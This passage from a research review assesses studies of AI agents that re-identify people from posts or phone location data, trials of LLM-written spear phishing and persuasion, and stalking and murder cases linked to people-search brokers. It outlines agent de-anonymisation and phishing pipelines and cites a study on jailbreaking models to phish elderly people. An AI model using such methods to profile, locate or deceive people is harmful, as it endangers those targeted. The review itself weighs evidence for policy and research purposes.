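Results were weaker on two smaller groups of Reddit users, with recall of 25% to 52% and precision of 72% to 90%. The Hacker News users were probably easy targets, since people who link to their LinkedIn page have no reason to avoid mentioning their employer in a comment.

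Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They ran the agent on 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. They had no answer key, so they compared each transcript with the proposed scientist's public profile, and they admit that they cannot fully verify the result.

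Other researchers have had similar success with these interviews. Li, whose work came first, identified six scientists from 24 interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) used a Gemini agent with web access and also identified six, but could not determine whether they were the same people. The interviews are a more realistic test than the Hacker News accounts because the experimenters did not have to hide anything themselves. But a scientist's description of a project can be almost as distinctive as a name, particularly if the project has led to a published paper. Few people reveal anything so specific when they complain about a landlord or review a restaurant.

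Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares two collections of accounts, without searching the web, to find pairs that belong to the same person. A language model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to shortlist possible matches. A model then reasons about the shortlist and picks the best candidate. Finally, the system gives the match a confidence score and does not report the match if the score is too low.

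At its best, this system reached 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost nobody. When it matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, it reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* puts the pool in that test at 89,000 users. Without the reasoning step, recall at 99% precision was only 4.4%.

Performance depended heavily on the material. When the system tried to link a person's accounts across different film discussion groups on Reddit, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. People who discuss only films apparently reveal much less about themselves than people who discuss their careers. In the main tests, every person the system looked for had a match in the pool, whereas an attacker working with real accounts would often be looking for someone who was not there.

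### From a phone's movements or a face to a name

In the experiment closest to the broker trade, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*) imagined an attacker who buys a phone's location history, without the owner's name, from a broker. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the use of their home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone positions around those addresses. They added errors, gaps and invented leisure trips to make the data look like a real broker dataset they had examined.

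The agent first worked out where the phone was at night and during the working day. It converted these locations into addresses, looked up the home in an official register of buildings, and searched public directories and other websites for someone who matched both addresses. It had instructions to stop when the evidence was weak, for example if the home was in a large apartment block.

The agent named 19 people and was right about 18, or 42% of all participants. The researchers had searched for each participant themselves and concluded that only 25 could be identified from public sources, so the agent found 72% of those it could reasonably have found. In two other cases, it had the right name but judged the evidence insufficient. Attempts took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Including the cost of failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $5.35.

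Thees and colleagues compare this with a 2007 experiment in which John Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from GPS records by looking up their probable home addresses in a free telephone directory. He correctly named about 5% of them. Much of the improvement may not be due to language models. Krumm's directory had no listing for 43% of the drivers' addresses, and the software that converted coordinates into addresses was poor. Thees and colleagues also generated their data around addresses they knew to be correct, while Krumm used real recordings. They did not test a simpler program or a human analyst on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the agent.

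Real broker data could make the task easier, for example by showing regular visits to a sports club that lists its members online, or harder, if its positions are less accurate. Switzerland's building register helped the agent decide whether an address belonged to one household or many, and an attacker in another country might not have an equivalent.

Profiling can also start from a photograph. According to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, is testing a prototype that takes a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. If the face match is wrong, the results describe the wrong person.

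### Agents' mistakes about people

Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers in the ETH Zurich trial found at least one error. But when the researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail, they found that only about 3% of the claims were false and could not settle another 2%. The two results are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reader who can check 100 claims has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>).

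Some mistakes were harmless. In one dossier, the agent mistook a pet cat's social media page for that of a volunteer's sister. Other mistakes could have damaged someone's reputation, as when the agent cast unfounded doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements. The hundreds of accurate claims around that one would make it easier for an employer to believe.

Chen and colleagues' profiles had a somewhat higher error rate. At 93% accuracy, about seven of 96 facts are false. The GPT-4.1 agent recorded slightly more facts about the academics than the Gemini agent, but about 21 of them were false. The human experts made no mistakes, so a buyer who needed 15 reliable facts might reasonably prefer an expert.

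Identifying the wrong person is usually a more serious error than making a false claim about the right one. Lermen and colleagues' agent linked 25 Hacker News accounts to the wrong people. In a real attack, each of those people might receive abuse or threats meant for the account's owner.

Wrong names would probably be more common outside the laboratory, because fewer of the targets would be identifiable. In the location experiment, the agent correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be identified, but it also named someone in one of the 16 cases where nobody could be. As a rough illustration, if an attacker ran it on 1,000 phones, of which only 100 had identifiable owners, it would name 72 people correctly and about 56 incorrectly at the same rates. Its precision would fall from 95% to 56%.

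Sixteen cases with one mistake are too few to give a precise error rate. But the general problem is well known, and Lermen and colleagues note that a guess is likely to be wrong when there was little chance of a match to begin with. An attacker can reduce such mistakes by requiring stronger evidence before accepting a name, but will then find fewer people, and someone who only wants a target for their anger may not take that precaution.

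### What commercial data contributed

An agent does not need a broker to build a long profile of someone who publishes a lot. Chen and colleagues' agent drew mostly on university and academic websites, LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub and social media. It found little or nothing about some sensitive kinds of information, because people and organisations rarely post the relevant clues. A broker might hold records that fill some of these gaps, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

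Paleka and colleagues let their agent use commercial databases. Antipov says these included services that search information from past leaks, but does not name any. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that the agent used only sources anyone can query online, since anyone can open an account with a commercial service. But because the agent had commercial data, their results do not measure what an agent can do with free web pages alone.

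Antipov does not report how many of the agent's answers depended on these databases. We can't infer this from the comparison with the investigators, because they were allowed to use paid databases too. The answer would matter for policy because removing listings from people-search sites could protect people if the agent found home addresses mainly there. If it found them through leaked files, opting out would not help. If it worked them out from family photographs and old news, neither brokers nor leaks would be to blame.

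Location data played a clearer part in the experiment by Thees and colleagues, because without it the agent would have had nobody to look for. But the attack works by finding the name of the person behind a location record, so it would not help a stalker who already knows the victim's name and wants the address. Once the agent has identified the phone's owner, the other positions in the record reveal more about that person's life.

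The names came from public directories and websites. Of the 43 participants, 19 appeared in a public residential register and 17 had their name and home address on other sites. The agent identified people in the register more easily than those with little online presence. In the United States, people-search sites could serve the same purpose. Thees and colleagues left these sites out, but suggest adding them could substantially improve an attacker's chances.

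An experiment to measure this would cost only about $490. The agent would answer the same 88 questions about seven people, with its larger budget of $70 per person, but with commercial databases and the free pages of people-search sites blocked. The correct answers are already known, so the drop in its score would show how much those sources had added for these seven people.

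## Experiments on phishing and persuasion that use personal details

A dossier is useful to a fraudster only if it makes someone more likely to comply. Researchers have tested whether personal details have this effect in phishing and persuasion trials. In phishing trials, they send deceptive emails and count how many people click a link. In persuasion trials, they use an AI model to generate arguments for an opinion or a charity, then measure whether people change their views or give money.

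Personal details could help with both phishing and persuasion, but for different reasons, so a detail that is useful for one may be useless for the other. In a phishing email, personal details make the sender seem genuine, because most strangers would not know them. In an argument, they help the writer choose points that will appeal to that reader.

### Phishing trials

Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to obtain money, passwords or access. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient.

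*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an early trial, run in 2024 on 101 people recruited around universities. The volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails and had given their university and field. For two of the four groups, an agent searched the web for each person's projects, interests and collaborators, and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the findings to write an email.

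| Writer of the email | Personal detail in it | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers (lightly edited by the researchers) | Almost none | 12% |
| Human experts | Broad research interests | 54% |
| AI alone | Individual projects, interests and contacts | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | Individual projects, interests and contacts | 56% |

People clicked on the AI emails far more often than on the spam, but the two also differed in topic and style, so personal details may not explain the gap. The experts' email is a better comparison. It described a cross-disciplinary research project that could interest people in many fields, and it was clicked as often as the emails based on research into each recipient. About 40% of the people who received AI emails said the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the experts' group, so people evidently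 noticed the extra detail.

But each group had only about 25 people, so a difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. A formatting fault also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. About eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the experts might have done worse without the fault.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger trial at a German university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. As part of the university's phishing training, they targeted all 7,741 employees whose addresses they had found. They entered each address into a search engine and gave the first five results to small open-weight models. The models wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and composed an email. The whole process cost about 3 cents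 per person.

The researchers report that 10.0% of people who received tailored emails clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. They conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate.

That comparison overstates the effect, because everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random selection of staff who did have public information, and these people clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails. The table compares only staff with public information and counts only delivered emails.

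| Length of the person's profile | Clicked a generic email | Clicked a tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
| Medium | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Long | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |
| All | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |

In this comparison, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but nearly all of it came from people with short or medium profiles. For people with the longest profiles, tailoring raised the click rate by less than one percentage point.

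Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models lost focus and wrote vaguer emails when they had a lot of material. Their measurements support this only weakly. For example, the typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. Another possibility is that staff with long profiles were mostly established academics, who already receive many dubious conference invitations. These staff were no more cautious than their colleagues about the generic emails, but those emails concerned a password and a staff survey.

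The difference in topic weakens the whole trial. Most of the tailored emails offered something academic, such as a conference or a collaboration, and these offers might have attracted more clicks than a password reset even without personal details. A fairer test would send half the staff a conference invitation that mentions their work and the other half the same invitation without the mention.

The trial also included 100 emails written by a senior researcher, who spent seven minutes on each person and could use only the kind of information that the models had. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked, which was more than twice the models' click rate. Skill in using the details therefore probably mattered more than having many of them. Stronger models have existed for some time, and an attacker who used one might come closer to the human result. The staff had been warned about a phishing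 exercise, which probably reduced the number of clicks.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. That is about 4.5% of the 268 emails sent, close to the rate for generic emails at the German university. The trial confirms that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people. It provides no evidence about whether personal details would deceive more of them, because the emails came from templates, with no research on the individual recipients, and there was no comparison group.

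### Details that help and details that arouse suspicion

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested which details matter by asking 180 American workers to describe their jobs and having GPT-4o write them phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail. The workers, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

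| Information available to the model | Average rating out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Compared with the least detailed emails, only the most detailed ones clearly increased how often participants said they would click. The final level of detail added both a coworker and a project, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Neither detail is typical of the broker files described earlier, which included jobs and relatives but not current work projects.

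Personal details also revealed some emails as phishing. About a third of the workers' comments on personal content were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One worker noticed that an email was about lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Others objected that a genuine request would have come by phone or through an internal messaging system. An agent that knows a great deal about someone may still not know how that person's office communicates.

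Among people who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and more people said they would simply delete it. If real employees behave the same way, a tailored attack could go unnoticed for longer, which would help the attacker even when most recipients are not fooled.

A profile might also help an attacker choose an approach. In Casoria and Romano's *Social-HUMINT* (2026), AI agents profiled volunteers from their public social media and predicted, better than chance, how they would rank several personalised approaches. But a volunteer's preference for one approach in a study is weak evidence that they would fall for it.

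### The dispute over personalised persuasion

Research on persuasion has produced seemingly contradictory results. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), personalisation increased the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader who had no personal data.

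An increase in odds sounds larger than the equivalent increase in probability. If a persuader succeeded half the time without personal data, raising the odds of success by 81.2% would bring the success rate to about 64%, which would still be a substantial effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect from personalisation. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion. Only some of the models had personal information about the participant. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation increased it by more than one point in any experiment.

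Other factors mattered more:

| Change to the model | Additional shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information | 0.43 points |
| Using a model about ten times larger | 1.59 points |
| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Selecting its most persuasive replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.50 points |

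Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal information therefore added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims, and GPT-4o could make more than 25 claims in a conversation when told to focus on facts. Many of the claims were false, and the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was given that instruction.

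The disagreement probably comes mainly from the choice of comparison. The two accounts of Salvi and colleagues' experiment are consistent if the persuader without personal data was a human debater. In that case, the 81.2% combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a person with the advantage of having personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the second effect by comparing models with and without personal information, so their result is the better guide to what the information itself adds.

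The kind of personal information the models received is a less likely explanation. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used participants' existing opinions and their reasons for them, and two of their methods added nine demographic and political facts. Their models had at least as much information, but it increased their persuasiveness less.

The conversational format may have reduced the gain from personal details. People reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model that starts with no information can still adapt its arguments after a reply or two. A phishing email has to succeed without those replies, so personal details collected in advance might matter more. If so, the large effect in the German trial and the small one in political conversations could both be right.

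In a newer experiment, reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short charity appeals and measured how they divided a real 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, others were tailored to someone with the opposite traits, and the rest were generic. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the other half.

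In the first study, with 658 participants, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was about a quarter of a cent. Both studies used the same AI-written appeals, so changes in the AI's writing cannot explain why the results differed. But the second study used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves.

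The results also depended on what was measured. In the second study, readers rated the AI's tailored and generic appeals as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), even though tailored appeals as a whole raised more money. *Sensed but Not Told* describes earlier experiments with the opposite pattern, in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect their donations. Relying on ratings could therefore hide a real effect on behaviour or suggest one that does not exist.

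### What purchased records might add

The trials used public web pages or participants' own answers, and none used records bought from a broker. The web pages mostly gave recent information about people's work, and the answers were mostly correct because participants were describing themselves. A broker's file contains more information about home life and spending, but it also contains more mistakes.

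Some broker fields resemble information in the trials, but others have no close equivalent.

| Broker field | How it could help an attacker | Nearest evidence from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, politics or religion | Choosing an argument or tone | Mixed results for charity appeals and a very small gain in political conversations |
| A relative's name | Making a false story believable | More stated clicks when an email could use a coworker's name and a shared project |
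| A bank or insurer | Choosing whom to impersonate | None |
| A recent purchase | Making a message seem expected | None |
| A predicted weakness, such as an interest in gambling | Choosing whom to attack | None |
| A phone number | Calling the victim | None, because the trials used email or online surveys |

The trials did not test whether a relative's name is more persuasive than a coworker's, or whether naming the recipient's bank helps, but both ideas are plausible. People are likely to act quickly if they think a family member is in trouble, and an alert from a bank where they have no account is easy to dismiss. Mentioning a recent purchase might be more convincing still. However, a message about a parcel is believable only while the buyer is waiting for it and would seem suspicious a month later, so an old purchase record would be of little use.

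An attacker can use a predicted weakness without mentioning it in the message. Suppose 2% of the public would respond to a fake prize, but 6% of people with a high score for gambling would. An attacker who buys a list of those people would get three times as many responses from the same number of messages. Targeting them raises the response rate as long as the score is right more often than chance.

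Most of the trials could not have detected any advantage from choosing victims, because they assigned people to messages at random. Random assignment is a good way to test the wording, since it makes the groups similar so that only the message differs. Heiding and colleagues similarly assume, when they calculate the profits from phishing, that the attacker knows nothing about people's income or gullibility before choosing whom to target. A broker's list could supply that information. The trials may therefore underestimate the value of broker data to a fraudster, even if personalised wording adds little.

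Errors would reduce that value. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, a wrongly tailored appeal did about as well as a generic one, so guessing would have done a fundraiser almost no harm. But those appeals did not state anything false about the reader, whereas a phishing email that names the wrong employer or calls an ex-husband the recipient's current husband makes a claim the recipient can check at once. Outdated records are probably a bigger problem for fraudsters who use them in the message than for those who use them only to choose victims.

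In principle, researchers could measure how much broker data adds to the success of phishing by sending the same kind of email to three random groups, using no personal details for the first, public details for the second, and public details plus a purchased record for the third. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the click rate from 10% to 12%, they would need about 3,800 people in each group. The German trial had only enough staff for two groups of that size. The researchers would also have to buy personal records on thousands of people, and asking those people's permission first could make them more wary of the emails.

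### Clicks and opinions as measures of harm

A click is only the first step in most frauds. The victim may still have to enter a password or send money, and may become suspicious first. A bank can also stop the payment. One of the older volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment. For their economic model, they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where the share of visitors who become customers ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. They then calculated an attacker's expected takings per email as:

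takings = *p* × *q* × *m*

Here *p* is the chance of a click, *q* is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and *m* is the amount gained, which they put at $136. The table shows the results for *p* = 53.8%, their unrounded click rate for fully automated emails. The last column is their estimate of how many people an attacker would have to target to recover the cost of building the system, which they put at about $16,000.

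| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Expected takings per email | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | 45,860 |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | 9,878 |
| 7.9% | $5.78 | 2,832 |

The break-even point varies by a factor of 16 because it depends on a number that nobody has measured for phishing. The click rate is also uncertain. At the 10% reported by Czybik and colleagues, the expected takings fall to between 8 cents and $1.07, which still exceeds the few cents that these automated emails cost but would not pay for even the $3 profiles described earlier.

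Personal details might also raise or lower *q*, but the trials do not show which. A tailored email could make victims trust the sender enough to continue. It could also attract people who are curious about a conference but would never pay for one, and those extra clicks would be worth less than ordinary ones. The average matters less in an attack on an organisation, because a single employee's password may be enough to get in.

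Changes in opinion are also a poor measure of control over someone. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants were paid to take part. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That is impressive for such a short conversation, but the participants had only changed how much they agreed with a political statement, not given up money or contact with their friends.

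A romance fraudster or an abusive partner works over weeks or months and can learn from each reply. Personal details may help at the start, by providing a reason to make contact, and then matter less as the victim reveals more. Or they could become more important later, if knowing about the victim's debts or family quarrels helps the attacker decide when to apply pressure. An experiment with one email or one conversation cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

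Harassment is even harder to study because the fear it causes is itself a harm. In a phishing trial, researchers can replace the dangerous part with a harmless web page and explain the deception immediately. But a message that convinces someone a stranger knows where their children go to school does harm even in an experiment. The threat may not frighten participants if researchers tell them in advance that it is fake, but withholding that information means harassing them. Even in phishing research, Francia and colleagues used a survey because a realistic trial would have sent deceptive messages about named coworkers to real workplaces.

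A harasser does not need to persuade anyone, because an accurate home address can frighten the recipient even in a clumsy message. Click rates and opinion scores are therefore poor measures of what a people-search record adds to harassment. Researchers could safely measure how quickly an agent finds a volunteer's address with the volunteer's consent. They mostly have to rely on victims' accounts and court records to learn what happens after a hostile person receives an address.

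## Documented cases of stalking, harassment and fraud

Attackers rarely explain where they got a victim's address. The clearest evidence comes from brokers' surviving order records, notes that police find, and attackers' confessions. Such evidence links people-search companies to murders in New Hampshire and Minnesota. There is much less of it for the attack on a federal judge's family in New Jersey, although that attack led to laws restricting what brokers may do with judges' addresses.

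### The murder of Amy Boyer

In October 1999 Liam Youens shot and killed Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old woman he had been stalking, as she left work in New Hampshire. He then killed himself. Between July and September he had placed five orders for information about her with Docusearch, a company that sold investigations and personal information through its website.

No attacker was left to put on trial, so the details might never have become public if Boyer's mother had not sued the company, its owners and a subcontractor. *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2002) lists her claims, which included wrongful death, invasion of privacy and breaches of consumer law. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in the case, *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003), sets out each order.

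| Date of order | Information requested | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | Date of birth | $20 | Dates for several women of the same name, none of them the right one |
| July 30 | Social Security number | $45 | Supplied, from a credit reporting agency |
| August 3 | Workplace | $109 | Not found, and refunded |
| August 20 | Workplace again | $109 | Supplied on September 8 |
| September 6 | Home address | $30 | Supplied the next day |

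Youens paid $204 after the refund, some of it for information he already had. He knew Boyer's home address and gave it to Docusearch when the first search returned the wrong women. More than five weeks later, the company sold him the same kind of information, though it may have reassured him that she still lived there.

Boyer's killer paid Docusearch twice for the location of her workplace, waited five weeks for it, and killed her there. Docusearch got the information from Boyer herself rather than from a database, through a subcontractor who telephoned her and lied about who was calling and why. The company's willingness to use deception was therefore more important than any stored record it supplied.

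Nobody can know whether Boyer would have lived if Docusearch had refused the order, since Youens might have gone to her home instead. But he knew where she lived all along and still kept paying to find out where she worked, which suggests that her workplace mattered to his plan.

An identity check would not have stopped him, because he gave his name, address and phone number and paid by credit card. Asking about his purpose might have worked better, but only if someone had checked his answers. Police later discovered that he ran a website that referred to stalking and killing Boyer.

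### What the court decided about Docusearch

The federal judge hearing the mother's suit asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court five questions about state law. In reply, the court held that brokers and private investigators who sell information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to an unreasonable risk of harm.

People normally have no duty to protect others from criminals. The court makes an exception for those whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime. It considered stalking and identity theft foreseeable results of selling personal information, especially when the seller knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

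A person could sue for intrusion if a broker took their Social Security number from a credit agency without permission, but they would have to prove that an ordinary person would find the intrusion offensive. They could not sue for intrusion if a broker sold their work address, because anyone can see people going to work. Intrusion law therefore protected the number more than the work address, even though Youens used the work address to find Boyer.

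The court held that the deceptive phone call could violate the state's consumer protection law. If a broker found the same workplace on a public web page, it would deceive nobody, and a victim's family would have to rely mainly on the general duty of care.

The court decided that the duty existed, but not whether Docusearch had breached it. Accounts of the ruling sometimes overstate it. For example, *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) states that the court found Docusearch had violated its duty. EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case* is more careful, with a headline stating that information sellers "may be liable".

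Sherman also mentions two criticisms of the case against Docusearch. The first is that a seller who can foresee stalking may not be able to foresee murder, but the court answered that the seller need not foresee the exact crime. The second is that the Social Security number was irrelevant because Youens already had the home address. That is a fair point about the number, but it does not apply to the workplace address.

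### The attack on Judge Salas's family

On July 19, 2020, a gunman came to the New Jersey home of federal judge Esther Salas. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband. In *Judicial Security in the Data Economy*, Ciolli (2026) describes the gunman as a lawyer who had apparently targeted Salas over her decisions in a case he had brought, and who planned to attack other judges.

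He seems to have found her address online, but it is unclear what type of site he used. Ciolli, citing a CNN report, refers to "publicly accessible online directories", which could mean people-search sites. The Third Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, said only that he researched the address "on the internet".

In her first public statement, Salas said that the gunman knew where she lived and which church she attended, and had "a complete dossier on me and my family", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal judge in New Jersey decries the shooting that killed her son* (2020). In a longer version of the statement, published in 700WLW's *Federal judge whose son was killed describes her final moments with him* (2020), she also warned that companies sell personal details that others can use for "nefarious purposes". She did not say that the gunman had bought anything from such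 a company. In its summary, the radio station went further than her words and reported her as saying that judges' information "is being sold to people with criminal intent".

The dossier probably drew on more than one source. A people-search site could have supplied the address and the names of relatives, but the gunman might have learned of the family's church from local news, social media or his own observation. He killed himself within hours, so he never explained his methods at a trial.

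Ciolli lists federal judges whom assassins killed at their homes in 1979 and 1988, before the web existed, so a determined attacker evidently could find a judge's house without online directories. The list does not show how many less determined people gave up looking.

### The shootings of Minnesota legislators

In the early hours of June 14, 2025, Vance Boelter shot and severely wounded John Hoffman, a Minnesota state senator, and his wife, Yvette, at their home. About 90 minutes later, he killed Melissa Hortman, a state representative and former Speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, Mark, at theirs. He also drove to the homes of two other lawmakers.

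Investigators found notebooks in his car that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers' homes?* (2025). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes an FBI affidavit that lists identifying such sites among his preparations. He had also noted that most property records in America are public.

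The list of websites does not prove that he used them. Five days after the shootings, the Star Tribune said it was unclear whether he had got the addresses from people-search sites or from state directories. The Legislature's official website had displayed lawmakers' home addresses for years. Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws* reported that Hoffman had published his home address on his legislative site.

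A year later, Boelter admitted in federal court that he had planned the attacks for months and used people-search sites to find the lawmakers' home addresses, according to MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026). He pleaded guilty to all six counts, two of them for stalking. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, according to PBS's *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life* (2026).

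Prosecutors were less specific about Boelter's sources. *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, mentions GPS navigation and the internet but no people-search site. The admission reported by MPR News establishes that he used such sites, but not which one supplied which address, whether he paid, or whether he also used the Legislature's website.

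### When two sources hold the same address

Hoffman's address was on a government page and probably on people-search sites too. Removing it from only one of these sources might make little difference, because an attacker could use the other. Removing it from both might leave the attacker without an address, or at least make the search harder. The fact that the address was already on a government page therefore does not mean that the people-search sites added nothing.

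The Legislature took down its members' addresses immediately after the shootings. Don Gemberling of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information, which campaigns for access to public records, told the Star Tribune that removing addresses from government sites "wouldn't change a thing", because people would turn to private companies. Brokers can keep an address after the original page is taken down. Gemberling is probably right about legislators who have lived in the same house for decades. Removal might do more for someone who has just moved and whose new address brokers do not yet have.

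Many legislators disclosed their addresses to prove they lived in the districts they represented. Minnesota had passed a law in 2024 to protect the addresses of judges and court staff, but it did not cover legislators.

People-search sites may also have been more useful to Boelter than is apparent from any single address, because they let a user look up state officials, federal officials or anyone else in the same way. His notebooks included federal officials, while the Legislature's website listed only its own members.

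### Public records and the effort of finding them

Many of the records that people-search sites sell come from government offices. Sherman argues, contrary to some people, that brokers add danger by republishing these public records, because collecting a paper record usually means travelling to an office during working hours and dealing with an official. To get criminal records from the police in Washington, DC, for example, a person typically has to fill in a form with several personal details and may have to show identification. A people-search customer can get records from home without dealing with anyone who might ask questions.

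Boelter's case gives each side some support. He could have found addresses on government pages, which supports the view that the information was already public. But those pages were also online and free, so the comparison is weak evidence about records that exist only in a courthouse.

Government offices have sometimes made their own records easier to find by putting them online. Sherman cites a 2005 report by the National Network to End Domestic Violence, which found that a Pennsylvania county court was publishing online the names and addresses of people who had obtained protection orders, and of their children. Someone hiding from an abuser could therefore become easier to find by asking a court for protection, even if no data broker copied the record.

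Sherman also discusses a letter from 54 civil society organisations opposing a proposal to let members of Congress have information about themselves removed. The organisations worried about censorship, and argued that existing laws against stalking and assault made much of the proposal unnecessary. The concern about censorship is serious, but the second argument is weak, because the prospect of a stalking charge was unlikely to deter the men who attacked Boyer, the Salas family and the Minnesota legislators. These men were all willing to commit murder, and two of them killed themselves.

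### Police officers' claims in New Jersey

Lawsuits can describe cases that never became national news, though often only as allegations. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, Pierre-Louis (2026) summarises claims by New Jersey police and correctional officers that people stalked them at home or threatened them or their families. The plaintiffs allege that, in the cases of at least two officers, the people responsible found the officers' home addresses through data brokers' websites.

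The New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide only what state of mind, if any, makes a company liable for damages under the state's law protecting officials' addresses. It did not examine whether the officers' account was true. The account is plausible, especially after Boelter's admission, but the officers are seeking damages from the companies they blame.

The same litigation involves more than 19,000 people who transferred their claims to Atlas, a company that helps people send removal requests. Atlas alleges that the defendants kept disclosing these people's addresses or phone numbers after receiving the requests. If so, the companies exposed thousands of people to some additional risk, but this would not show that those people were stalked.

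### Evidence from victims and support organisations

Many stalking victims are hiding from someone they know. A former partner may already know the victim's birth date, relatives, friends and habits, so a long dossier may add little beyond the victim's current address.

An old address, though a nuisance to a marketer, can also help an attacker find a victim. Sherman quotes a survivor of domestic violence who told ABC News in 2017 that it was frightening to think an attacker could type in a name and see "any known address that you've stayed at", because that offered a way to start looking. A former neighbour or landlord might know where the victim went.

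Organisations that support victims have warned about these searches for years. The National Domestic Violence Hotline lists public records, online search services and hired investigators among the ways stalkers collect information. Sherman also cites a warning from Safety Net, a project of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, that even someone who has never heard of people-search sites can easily find and use them. An expert quoted by The Independent reported seeing broker information used for abuse "with alarming frequency", particularly in stalking and coercive control.

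Such organisations and experts are well placed to know that the misuse happens, but their warnings do not measure how common it is. People who seek help are not a random sample of victims, and they may have to guess how they were found. A victim who finds her address on a people-search site could reasonably suspect the site, even if a relative had given the address away.

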